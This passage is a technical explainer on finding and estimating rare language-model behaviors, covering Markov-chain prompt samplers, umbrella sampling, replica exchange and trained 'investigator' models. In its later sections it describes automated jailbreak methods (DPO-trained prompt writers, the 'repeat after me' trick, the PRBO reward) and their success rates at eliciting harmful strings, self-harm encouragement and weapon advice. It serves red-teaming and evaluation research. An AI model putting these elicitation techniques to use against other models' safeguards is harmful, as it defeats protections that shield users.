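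To keep the categories and queries realistic, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They used the results to train two models, one that writes categories and one that writes queries in a given category. Another set of models scores how badly a response violates a principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The twelve principles were adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

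Two algorithms search for high-scoring queries. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category writer to produce high-scoring categories. It doesn't train the query writer, so the queries stay natural. Query-category iteration resembles evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring queries found so far, and a language model describes what they have in common. The algorithm then samples new queries from that description, from versions of it with some attributes removed, and from random categories. The best of these enter the pool.

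Each algorithm could send 102,400 queries to the target model. The baseline spent the same budget on random categories. These are the average scores of the best category found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Principle violated | Random categories | Category-level reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No support for illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
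| No religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |

The scores have no natural unit and can only be compared within a row. Both algorithms also beat the baseline on the three other models in this comparison, including GPT-4.1-Mini. Query-category iteration improved faster at first, but reinforcement learning usually ended slightly ahead.

Many high-scoring categories contained queries that openly asked for bad behavior. Rahn and colleagues therefore added a filter that gives such queries the minimum score, and the search then found failures on innocent requests. When asked to list prison survival tools, GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories of China as if they were its own. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, Llama predicted that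 AI would rule humanity. Rahn and colleagues note that questions about future technology are far more likely to get this answer if they are both written in Chinese and phrased as a request for a sequential list.

Results like these are much closer to B than to C, but they still don't show how common the behavior is. A category's score doesn't account for the share of real queries that belong to it, and a category with four or five conditions may be rare.

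The method also works best for categories that often trigger misbehavior. Kind B triggers it once in a thousand queries, so a sample of 16 would include an instance only 1.6% of the time. A graded score could still identify B, but only if B's ordinary responses already look somewhat worse than those of other categories.

### From optimization to inference

A more general remedy is to put the input distribution into the objective. Let q be a sampler, and subtract a penalty for how far it strays from p:

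F(q) = Σ q(x) s(x) − T × KL(q ‖ p)

The number T, called the temperature, sets the size of the penalty. (It is separate from the temperature used to sample the target's responses.) The best q has a simple formula. Define

q*(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(s(x)/T)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(x) = T log [q*(x) / p(x)] + T log Z

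Substituting this into F(q), the terms containing p cancel and leave

F(q) = T log Z − T × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the unique maximizer. It is the input distribution *tilted* toward high scores. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the result through statistical physics and control theory, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

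If the score is log p(behavior | x) and T = 1, then exp(s(x)/T) is p(behavior | x) and Z is p(behavior). The tilted distribution becomes p(x) × p(behavior | x) / p(behavior), which is the posterior p(x | behavior). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the objective this way for language models in general, with p as the prior and the score as evidence. With this score, the maximum of F(q) is log p(behavior), so the value that any other sampler achieves is a lower bound on log p(behavior).

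Changing the temperature in the worked example shows how the two kinds of search are related:

| T | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 0.05% |
| 1 (the posterior) | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.0004% | 4% | 96% |

At very high temperatures, q* is nearly the same as the input distribution. As T approaches zero, q* puts all its probability on C, as a pure optimizer would. B and C are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.67. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, this crossover happens when T equals the difference in score divided by the difference in log prior probability.

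The logarithm in the score is essential. Suppose a tester uses the behavior rate itself as the score, which is equivalent to using a writer's average reward when the judge gives 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. B's score is then 0.001, barely above A's, while C's is 0.5. Lowering T raises C's share but leaves B's at about 1% until C takes over, so no temperature gives a distribution close to the posterior. However, the logarithm is hard to estimate for a rare behavior, because a prompt with no hits in a hundred responses has an estimated rate of zero and a log score of minus infinity.

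Zero-or-one scores do work if the sampler generates whole transcripts, prompt and response together. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every hit by the same factor, exp(1/T), so the hits keep their original proportions at any temperature. Lowering T only raises the share of hits, which brings q* closer to the posterior over transcripts. Dymetman gives a formula for the temperature that produces a desired share. For the behavior in the worked example, reaching 90% hits requires a T of about 0.074.

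### Why a likelihood penalty isn't enough

Many searches try to keep prompts realistic by adding log p(x) to the score. This is only part of the KL penalty, which has two components, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out:

−KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log p(x) + H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out q is. Without the entropy term, the objective is the average of s(x) + T log p(x) over the sampler's inputs. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so the sampler does best by always producing the input with the highest total. The likelihood term makes that input more plausible but doesn't reward the sampler for producing any others.

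In the worked example, C beat each of B's million wordings when the score included the prior. At T = 1 with the log score, C's total is −14.5, and the total for any single wording of B is −25.3. Spreading the sampler evenly over all million wordings of B adds an entropy of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, which raises the total to −11.5, higher than C's. The full posterior, which also includes A and C in the right proportions, gets −11.4, the highest possible value.

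In practice, trained prompt writers often miss the best q and collapse onto a few inputs, even with the entropy term. Low temperatures also make the target itself narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at T = 0.001, a commonly used setting, if two inputs are equally common but one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring input becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

Nor can a tester usually compute q*(x) directly, since Z is a sum over every possible input. But Z cancels when two inputs are compared:

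q*(x₁) / q*(x₂) = [p(x₁) / p(x₂)] × exp([s(x₁) − s(x₂)] / T)

This ratio requires only the prior probabilities and scores of the two inputs.

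## Sampling inputs with Markov chains

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs only this ratio to sample from a distribution whose total nobody can compute. It generates a Markov chain, a sequence of inputs in which each one depends only on the input before it. When the target distribution is the posterior, each step works like this:

1. Take the current input x and propose a changed version, x′. Write φ(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x.
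2. Compute the acceptance ratio, r = [p(x′) × p(behavior | x′)] / [p(x) × p(behavior | x)] × [φ(x | x′) / φ(x′ | x)].
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below r, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Record the current input, counting x again if the chain stayed there.

Both posterior probabilities are divided by p(behavior), so it cancels in step 2, as Z did, and the tester doesn't need to know how rare the behavior is.

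Suppose A, B and C from the worked example are single inputs, and each step proposes one of the other two with equal probability. The chain is at B and the proposal is C. Share × rate is 10⁻⁵ for B and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for C, so r = 0.05. If the random number is 0.62, the chain stays at B and B is counted again. For a move from C to B, r is 20, so the chain always accepts it. Moves from B to C and from C to B are equally frequent only when the chain visits B 20 times as often as C, which is their ratio in the posterior.

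The last factor in r corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. If the algorithm proposed C from B five times as often as B from C, r would drop from 0.05 to 0.01, and in the long run the algorithm would still visit B 20 times as often as C.

The chain's samples are guaranteed to match the posterior only in the long run, and only if the proposals can eventually reach every input. *Mixing* is the speed at which a chain moves between all the regions it should visit, and it depends almost entirely on the choice of proposal.

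### Replacing one token

Wu and Hilton looked for prompts after which a small transformer's most likely next token is a chosen one. Each prompt either has this property or doesn't, so the posterior gives a chain no hint of which non-hits are close. They therefore sampled from a tilted distribution, with the target token's logit as the score s(x). (A logit is the raw number that a model computes for a token before converting it to a probability.)

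Their method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), turns GCG's token replacement into a proposal. It picks a random position i in the prompt and computes the gradient there, which gives a predicted effect g(v) on the logit for every possible token v. It then draws the replacement with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) × exp(g(v)/T), where pᵢ is the input distribution for that position. The acceptance ratio is

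r = [pᵢ(new) / pᵢ(old)] × exp([s(x′) − s(x)] / T) × [φ(x | x′) / φ(x′ | x)]

Suppose T is 1, the new token is a fifth as common as the old one and raises the logit by 2, and the algorithm was twice as likely to propose this replacement as it would be to propose undoing it. Then r = 0.2 × 7.39 × 0.5, or about 0.74. If the gradient's predictions were exact, r would always be 1, so the accept-or-reject step in effect corrects the gradient's errors. This requires computing a second gradient at the proposed prompt.

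For each target token, Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps over prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk, the *burn-in*, because those steps still depend on the random starting prompt. They used the remaining 65,536 samples to estimate the token's probability by importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu also found that guidance helped. They run chains through a model's internal activations as part of a splitting method. Their best unguided walks had a typical tuning loss about twice that of the guided ones, despite taking twice as many steps.

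Wu and Hilton's inputs have independent tokens, but replacing one token at a time is much harder with a fluent prior. Turning "Good morning" into "Thank you" means passing through "Thank morning" or "Good you", and a language model gives both a very low probability. Replacing many tokens at once doesn't solve this, because most such proposals fail. For this reason, Zhou and Ou (2026) went back to single-token moves in *BayesPO*, which used a language-model prior to search for task instructions. They built a sampler but kept only the best prompt the chain visited, so they used it as an optimizer that returns a single example.

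### Cutting a text and regenerating the rest

Another kind of move keeps the text fluent throughout. It comes from *transition path sampling*, which chemists developed to study rare molecular events, such as a molecule changing shape. Most versions pick a point along an existing trajectory, alter the momentum there, and "shoot" a new trajectory forward and backward in time from that point (Falkner, Coretti and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*).

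Text runs only forward, so the language-model version cuts the text at a random point, keeps everything before the cut and has the model write a new ending. If the model that rewrites the ending also defines the prior, the acceptance ratio becomes very simple. The prior probabilities of the two texts differ only in their endings, and the algorithm proposes each ending with exactly its prior probability, so these factors cancel. For prompts of equal length,

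r = p(behavior | x′) / p(behavior | x)

If the lengths differ, r also includes a factor of the old length divided by the new length, because a uniformly random cut is less likely to fall at any given point in a longer text.

The same move works for responses to a fixed prompt. The target is the model's distribution weighted by exp(b × f(x)), where f(x) is a number measured on the whole text. The bias b plays the role of 1/T, and a negative b favors low values of f. The acceptance ratio is exp(b × [f(x′) − f(x)]). With b = 0.5, a new ending that lowers f from 8 to 6 has a 37% chance of acceptance. The tester must be able to have the model continue a partly written text, but doesn't need any token probabilities.

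### Rare completions from a small story model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used this approach not only to sample but also to estimate probabilities with error bars. They studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued the same opening, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc".

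They measured two quantities. One was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age that a text requires:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a child aged five to six and a score of 14 to a university student, so a high score is a kind of failure for this model. Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15, partly because the chains moved better with the cap.

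For each quantity, they ran some chains toward high values and others toward low values. Each chain went through ten biases of increasing strength, with 40,000 steps at each. This gradual increase, called *annealing*, meant that the chain started every stage close to the region that the stage's bias favored. They discarded the first 10% of each stage and all samples from any bias at which the chains disagreed too much. This left about seven million of the eight million completions, including 200,000 from plain sampling.

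Biased samples don't give probabilities directly, since strong biases make extreme texts common. *Umbrella sampling* solves this by combining runs whose score ranges overlap. Suppose that in plain sampling, a score of 10 is 1,000 times as common as a score of 12, and a score of 14 never appears. A biased run produces both 12s and 14s, and dividing out the known bias shows that 12 is 500 times as common as 14. Multiplying the two ratios shows that 10 is 500,000 times as common as 14.

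The version that Dorman and colleagues used is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which pools all the runs at once. It gives each sample the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ exp(bⱼ f(x)) / Z(bⱼ)]

Here αⱼ is the share of samples from run j, and Z(bⱼ) is the average of exp(bⱼ f(x)) over the model's ordinary completions. These averages are not known in advance, but the weighted samples provide an estimate of each, which gives one equation per unknown. A computer solves the equations together.

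Umbrella sampling depends on overlap between neighboring runs. Terrier, Marinica and Athènes (2015), in *Using Bayes formula to estimate rates of rare events*, note that it has trouble converging when the biased and original distributions overlap too little. Dorman and colleagues calculated how often a sample drawn under one bias would occur under the next, and set 3% as the minimum.

To get error bars, they used the *bootstrap*. They drew whole chains with replacement until they had as many as in the original set, then repeated the entire analysis on the new set. They did this 100 times, and the spread of the results gave a 96% interval. Drawing individual completions would have made the intervals too narrow, because neighboring completions in a chain share much of their text.

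Plain sampling, given the same number of tokens, produced few or no completions with extreme values. The combined chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower, with far narrower relative error bars in the tails. They also produced texts with readability scores well beyond anything in the training data. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, including one that introduces a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave such text a fairly high probability. With other openings, the chains usually reached further than plain sampling, but they did worse in one tail, probably because the biases suited a different prompt.

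However, the error bars don't account for all the uncertainty. When Dorman and colleagues compared the full chains with their first halves, some tail estimates changed by nearly their whole value. These changes were slightly smaller than the half-width of the interval or about equal to it. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, and that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

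The work took on the order of a billion tokens, which Dorman and colleagues compare to about a second of Google's worldwide processing. At the 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported, it would be about two seconds. Running that many tokens is affordable even with a large model, but it covers only one prompt, and the behaviors that worry developers are rarely as easy to grade as readability.

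### How chains get stuck

A chain finds rare text by making many small improvements, which a yes-or-no behavior doesn't allow. If f is 1 for hits and 0 otherwise, the acceptance ratio between two non-hits is 1. Before its first hit, the chain therefore accepts every proposal and moves through the ordinary distribution, so it finds that hit about as slowly as plain sampling.

An exception is the method in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), which samples text that must satisfy a hard constraint, such as being valid input for a program. Every proposal satisfies the constraint by construction, so the chain never leaves the set of hits and converges to the true conditional distribution. No such construction can guarantee that a prompt will make a model misbehave. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing a yes-or-no safety label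 with a graded proxy, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe text. This helps only with forms of the behavior that raise the proxy, so dangerous advice in calm, polite language would remain as hard to find as before.

Even with a good score, a chain may fail to cross from one type of trigger to another. Suppose that changing any token of C gives a string that is as likely as C to be typed but produces the behavior only as often as an everyday request does. A symmetric proposal to leave C is then accepted with probability 10⁻⁶ / 0.5, or two in a million. A chain that starts at C will stay there for about 500,000 proposals, although C accounts for only 4% of occurrences. A chain that starts at B will probably never find C.

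Chains that cut a text and regenerate the rest get stuck for a different reason. The start of a text often determines what kind of text it will be, but a random cut rarely falls there. If that choice is made at token 5 of 1,000, only one cut in 200 reopens it. Such a cut also discards nearly everything that gave the text its extreme score. Dorman and colleagues point out that the typical text that replaces it will usually be rejected, and their strongly biased chains often got stuck in repetitive text.

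Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to improve models' reasoning by running a chain whose target is p(x)^α with α above 1, which favors responses that the model already gives a high probability. They warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. To partly address this, they build the response in blocks and run the chain on the response so far before adding the next block.

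Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, cut most often where the entropy of the model's next-token distribution jumps, a sign that several continuations have become plausible. The acceptance ratio then has to include the probability of choosing that cut in both the current and the proposed text. When they regenerated solutions to math problems from such points, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for cuts at points with the smallest jumps. They prove that, in an idealized model where all choices are about equally good, their chain mixes in a number of steps proportional to the number of decisions. With uniform cuts, the number of steps is at least proportional to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision.

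Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, compared Karan and Du's chain with a greedy climber over 400 steps. As α rose, the chain accepted proposals almost entirely for their higher likelihood and then stagnated. A tester whose chain behaves this way is running an optimizer, and the texts it returns aren't a sample from any particular distribution.

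### Telling whether a chain has mixed

The simplest check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The Gelman–Rubin statistic puts a number on the comparison. For chains of L steps,

GR = (L − 1)/L + (variance of the chains' averages) / (average variance within a chain)

GR approaches 1 as the chains' averages get closer together. Suppose readability varies within each chain with a standard deviation of 2, and the chains' averages have a standard deviation of 0.7. The ratio of variances is 0.49 / 4, so GR is about 1.12. Dorman and colleagues required a value below 1.1, so they would discard these samples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which fits a statistical model to language models' choices, requires a value below 1.01.

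A single chain can also reveal slow mixing through its *autocorrelation*, the correlation ρₖ between values k steps apart. If it fades slowly, successive samples carry little new information. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average:

n / (1 + 2 × Σₖ ρₖ)

If the correlation starts near 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, the denominator is 199, so 40,000 steps are equivalent to about 200 independent samples. *Multiple latent orderings* recommends at least 100.

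Passing these checks doesn't prove that the chains have covered the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable regions with no route between them, and each of four chains starts in one of them at random. There is a one-in-eight chance that all four start in the same region, in which case they will agree with each other but miss half of the posterior. Real starting points are often worse than random ones. If 32 walks start from the input distribution of the worked example, there is about a 0.003% chance that any of them starts at C. *Conditioned Langevin Dynamics enables efficient sampling of transition paths* (2016) describes the same weakness in molecular simulation, where the sampled trajectories depend strongly on the initial path.

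The statistics also describe only the quantity the tester measures. Two chains could have the same average readability even if one produces legal jargon and the other repeats "ru".

It helps to start some chains from hits that other methods found. If an optimizer found a hit in region C, a chain started there would give different results from chains started in region B, which would reveal the problem. The comparison can't show how much weight to give each region, because chains that never cross between regions provide no information about the regions' relative size.

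### Tempering and replica exchange

Tempering makes crossings easier by flattening the distribution. At a higher temperature T, the chain accepts worse inputs more often, so it can pass through them on its way to good ones. But it then samples the flattened distribution instead of the target distribution.

*Replica exchange*, also known as parallel tempering, runs chains at several temperatures at once and occasionally proposes that two neighbors swap inputs. If the colder chain has temperature T₁ and input x₁, and the hotter one has T₂ and x₂, the acceptance ratio for the swap is

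exp([1/T₁ − 1/T₂] × [s(x₂) − s(x₁)])

In a proposed swap between two chains, the colder chain always accepts a better-scoring input. With temperatures of 1 and 2, it has a 61% chance of accepting an input that scores one point lower. The coldest chain still samples from its intended distribution, because swaps leave every chain's target distribution unchanged, but it can jump to regions that the hotter chains have found.

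Dorman and colleagues recommend this for their stuck chains but didn't try it. Zhou and Ou used it to search for a prompt that would make a model complete a line of poetry. A single chain stayed near a wrong completion, while a swap brought in a better prompt that recovered the correct line.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, tested replica exchange on reasoning problems, with p(x)^α as the target and a different α for each chain. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B got 78.3% right with swaps, 76.7% with the same number of chains but no swaps, and 75.3% with a single chain using the same total number of tokens. The swaps therefore improved accuracy beyond what the extra computation provided. However, a sampler could score well on this test while visiting regions in the wrong proportions, because the scores only measure whether it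 reached good answers.

Running four chains took only 3% more time than running one, because a graphics processor can update them together, but it took 3.7 times as much of the memory that stores intermediate results. With three chains on a newer model, the time rose by 72%. The temperatures also need tuning. If neighbors are too far apart they rarely swap, and if they are too close the extra chains are wasted. Theodoropoulos and colleagues give a formula for the average number of rounds that an input needs to travel from one end of a ladder of K chains to the other and back, when every swap has acceptance probability a:

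K × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − a)/a]

For four chains, that is 16 rounds if a is 0.5 and 112 if a is 0.1.

They also found an error that swaps can't repair. Some earlier programs regenerated text only up to its current length, so a text could become shorter but never longer. In a two-token example, such a chain ends up producing only one-token texts, although a third of the target probability belongs to longer ones. Letting every proposal run to a fixed maximum length fixes this. The same error could affect any sampler for prompts of varying length, so it is worth checking for.

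Replica exchange works only if a hot chain can find the missing region. If no score leads toward C, even the hottest chain can find it only by chance, as in plain sampling.

Time is often a tighter limit than memory, because each step has to wait for the one before. *Power-SMC* (2026) measured Karan and Du's method at 16 to 28 times the latency of ordinary text generation when producing a single response per problem. Each new behavior also requires a new run. Wu and Hilton ran a separate set of walks for each target token, typically with 256 target tokens for each model and input distribution.

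## Training a model to generate the inputs

*Amortized inference* replaces these repeated searches with one long training run. A language model is trained on many behaviors, after which it can write prompts for a new one from a description, using about as much compute as ordinary text generation. Perez and colleagues trained an early prompt writer of this kind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), but their model was trained to elicit harmful responses in general and took no description of a particular one. The investigator models of Li and colleagues do take a description, which in the simplest case is the exact response wanted.

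### Reversing the forward problem

Li and colleagues began with supervised training. They had the target model (Llama-3.1 8B) continue a million 64-token passages of web text, then trained a second copy of Llama to predict each passage from its continuation.

This is a sound way to learn a posterior. If the prompts come from the input distribution and the target samples its responses, then the prompts that happen to precede a given response are exact draws from the posterior for that response. Training on them minimizes the forward KL divergence, so it penalizes the investigator for missing prompts that really do lead to the response. (Li and colleagues always took the target's most likely continuation, so their version corresponds to random inputs with deterministic outputs.)

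This step is weak because its training pairs show what the target usually does. A million draws from the earlier worked example would contain only eleven or twelve cases of the behavior. The investigator trained this way wrote prompts on the right subject, but those prompts seldom made the desired response likely enough.

### The objective as a lower bound

The later steps train the investigator on prompts it writes itself, with the three-part objective introduced earlier. For any behavior and any sampler q, it is

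L(q) = E_q[log p(behavior | x)] + β₁ H(q) + β₂ E_q[log p(x)]

where E_q is an average over the sampler's prompts. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is the KL-penalized score F(q) from the discussion of optimization, with log p(behavior | x) as the score and T = 1, so raising it brings q closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this *variational inference*. It turns the problem of sampling from a distribution into the problem of adjusting q until a number stops rising.

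Written out, the lower bound that any sampler provides is

log p(behavior) ≥ E_q[log p(behavior | x)] − KL(q ‖ p)

and the gap between the two sides is KL(q ‖ posterior). Here is the bound for four samplers in the worked example, with natural logarithms and each kind of input treated as a single input:

| What the sampler produces | Average log behavior rate | Divergence from input distribution | Lower bound |
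|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | −6.91 | 4.61 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Only C | −0.69 | 13.82 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A, B and C equally often | −7.14 | 5.04 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The posterior | −7.23 | 4.14 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |

The true value is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. The sampler that produces only C has by far the highest behavior rate but the loosest bound, because its inputs are so unlike what people type. The gap is a reverse KL divergence, so the sampler that produces only B again has a tighter bound than the one that covers all three kinds. A tight bound is therefore weak evidence of coverage.

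The bound does drop when a sampler repeats itself word for word, falling to 10⁻¹¹ if the sampler always writes the same one of B's million wordings. A low bound may mean that the behavior is rare or that the sampler is poor, and the bound alone doesn't show which. Reweighting the sampler's hits can give an unbiased estimate instead of a bound.

### Preference training and "repeat after me"

To raise the objective, Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons. The investigator writes several prompts for a response y. For each pair of prompts, the winner x_w is the one that gives y the higher probability, and x_l is the loser. Training then maximizes the average of

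log σ(β log [q(x_w | y) / q_ref(x_w | y)] − β log [q(x_l | y) / q_ref(x_l | y)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and q_ref is a frozen reference model. The expression rises as the investigator makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than the reference does. A larger β keeps it closer to the reference.

In theory, DPO approximately maximizes L(q) with β₁ = β₂ = β if the reference is the input distribution. But Li and colleagues used the current investigator as the reference in each round, so the prior shifts during training. The comparisons also record only which prompt won, so a prompt that is a thousand times better than its rival counts the same as one that is barely better, even though the posterior depends on those ratios.

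In some runs, the investigator came to rely on one trick. When it had to elicit the words "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote a prompt that began "repeat after me" and then gave the words. This trick works for almost any string because language models readily repeat text, and each time a prompt using it wins a comparison, the trick becomes more common in the next batch. After too many rounds of DPO, performance dropped sharply and the investigator began producing gibberish.

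### Penalizing strategies already found

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a series of investigators, each of which loses reward for writing what the earlier ones would have written. In round i, the reward for a prompt is

log p(y | x) − λ log q̄ᵢ₋₁(x | y)

where q̄ᵢ₋₁ is the average of the investigators from all previous rounds. Once the first investigator has learned to write "repeat after me", such prompts have a high probability under q̄, so the second investigator has to find something else. The final sampler picks one of the investigators at random each time it writes a prompt.

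This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. The objective can be regrouped as

L(q) = E_q[log p(y | x)] + (β₁ − β₂) H(q) − β₂ KL(q ‖ p)

DPO can handle the reward and the KL penalty but not the extra entropy. Frank–Wolfe replaces that entropy with its slope at the current mixture. The slope for a prompt x is −log q̄(x | y) plus a constant, so giving a prompt a little more probability raises the entropy most if the mixture rarely produces it. The log term is the penalty in the reward, with λ = β₁ − β₂.

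It follows that the penalty disappears when β₁ and β₂ are equal, which is the case in which the objective leads to the posterior. With unequal weights, the best sampler is proportional to

[p(y | x) × p(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

For web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which raises p(y | x) to the power 1.67 and p(x) to the power 0.17, so the prior has little effect. In the worked example, this sampler would produce C more than 99.9% of the time if each kind were a single input. If A and B each had a million wordings, it would produce B 94% of the time, because the extra entropy favors kinds with many wordings. The posterior gives B 87% and C 4% in both cases.

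### How well the investigators worked

In a test on 4,096 continuations of web text, the investigators had to find a prompt that made each continuation likely. Higher is better in every column:

| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| With DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four Frank–Wolfe rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

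Training with DPO produced better prompts but cut their entropy by more than half. The prompts from the combined rounds were worse than DPO's on average, but the best of them was better, as one would expect from a more varied set. In one round the model learned to put a table of facts before the desired text, and in another it learned to write an opening that led naturally into that text.

Li and colleagues tested for harmful outputs using AdvBench, a collection of harmful strings and requests. The investigator generated 25 prompts for each item and submitted the one that gave the desired response the highest probability. With DPO alone, it got the target to produce 98.8% of 574 harmful strings and comply with all 50 harmful requests. The gradient-guided method GCG had succeeded on 57% of strings and 56% of requests, but against an older Llama model and a different selection of items. An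 investigator with a billion parameters reached 100% on the strings and 84% on the requests, so the investigator can be much smaller than the target.

In the Frank–Wolfe experiment, supervised training alone succeeded on 42% of the harmful requests. The four rounds succeeded on 80% to 98%, with entropies from 0.29 to 0.55. Li and colleagues report an entropy of 2.08 for the combined model, but that figure probably isn't comparable with the others. An equal mixture of four samplers can exceed their average entropy by at most ln 4, which would make the maximum here 1.77.

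The prompts also worked on models the investigator had never trained against. On the harmful requests, they succeeded 98% of the time on a larger Llama model and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude rate fell to zero when Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with synthetic conversations in the supervised step. WildChat may contain attacks that people wrote, and the investigator may have learned the transferable ones from it.

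A behavior described in words requires an extra stage, in which one model writes a response that would satisfy the rubric. The investigator then writes a prompt that would lead to that response. If each model sampled from the correct posterior, the two stages together would too, as long as the judge's score depends only on the response. Training the investigator directly on the judge's score did not improve on supervised training.

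Li and colleagues tested this on 3,600 rubrics for common misconceptions. To elicit the claim that red angers bulls, an investigator model generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target's answer was that the cape's color and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. For 85% of the rubrics, at least one of 25 prompts worked, compared with 82% after supervised training alone. If all the rubrics were equally hard, a success rate of only about 7% per prompt would be enough to reach 85% in 25 tries.

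Li and colleagues describe their investigators as emulating the posterior over prompts. Success rates and entropies aren't enough to confirm this, because doing so requires comparing the investigators' prompts with samples from the true posterior.

### Transluce's propensity bound

For an exact string, the target's token probabilities give log p(y | x), so the reward is informative even when the probability is 10⁻²⁰. The probability of satisfying a rubric can't be computed this way, because too many responses might satisfy it. If the investigator's early prompts all fail, they all get the same reward, and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from.

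In June 2025, Transluce published a solution in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. Its *propensity bound*, or PRBO, applies the variational argument to responses as well as prompts. It samples responses from a proposal g(y | x), such as an altered copy of the target that shows the behavior more readily, and then corrects for the alteration. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, write it, a prompt x whose sampled response is y gets the reward

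λ S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log g(y | x)

Here S is the judge's score and λ sets its weight. The average of this reward over responses from g is a lower bound on

log E[exp(λ S(x, y))]

where the average is now over the target's ordinary responses. Burzyński and colleagues shift the scores so that a response meeting all six of their criteria gets 0 and a worthless one gets −100. With λ = 1.1, a perfect response contributes 1 to the average and a response that misses a single criterion contributes less than 10⁻⁸. The expression is then almost exactly the log of the elicitation probability, unless that probability is itself around 10⁻⁸ or lower.

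Suppose the altered copy gives the same dangerous answer to two prompts, and the original target would give that answer with probability 10⁻⁸ to the first and 10⁻⁷ to the second. A thousand ordinary responses to each prompt would almost certainly contain no hits. PRBO gives the second prompt a reward 2.3 higher (the natural logarithm of 10), so training can still steer the investigator toward prompts like the second.

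The bound is tight if the proposal produces hits in the same proportions as the target does. If the proposal favors wordings that make up only a thousandth of the target's hits, the bound will be about a thousand times too low. PRBO concerns the prompts the investigator writes, so it becomes a bound on p(behavior) only after we subtract KL(q ‖ p) for those prompts.

According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the lab used PRBO to train reinforcement learning agents to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found previously unknown behaviors in these models, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. A year later, in WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues found similar responses in newer models.

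A later version of PRBO also samples one ordinary response y₀ from the target and uses

max{PRBO reward, λ S(x, y₀)} − log 2

Ordinary responses become informative once the investigator's prompts start producing the chosen behavior. Subtracting log 2 keeps the bound valid, because the average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one.

Burzyński and colleagues tested this version on dangerous requests that models normally refuse. They trained one investigator on eight behaviors, then tested it on 39 others. On those 39, 60% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma 4 31B and 63% against gpt-oss-120b. When the training didn't use PRBO, the success rates were 7% and 56%. This is good evidence that one investigator can learn things about a target that apply beyond the behaviors it was trained on.

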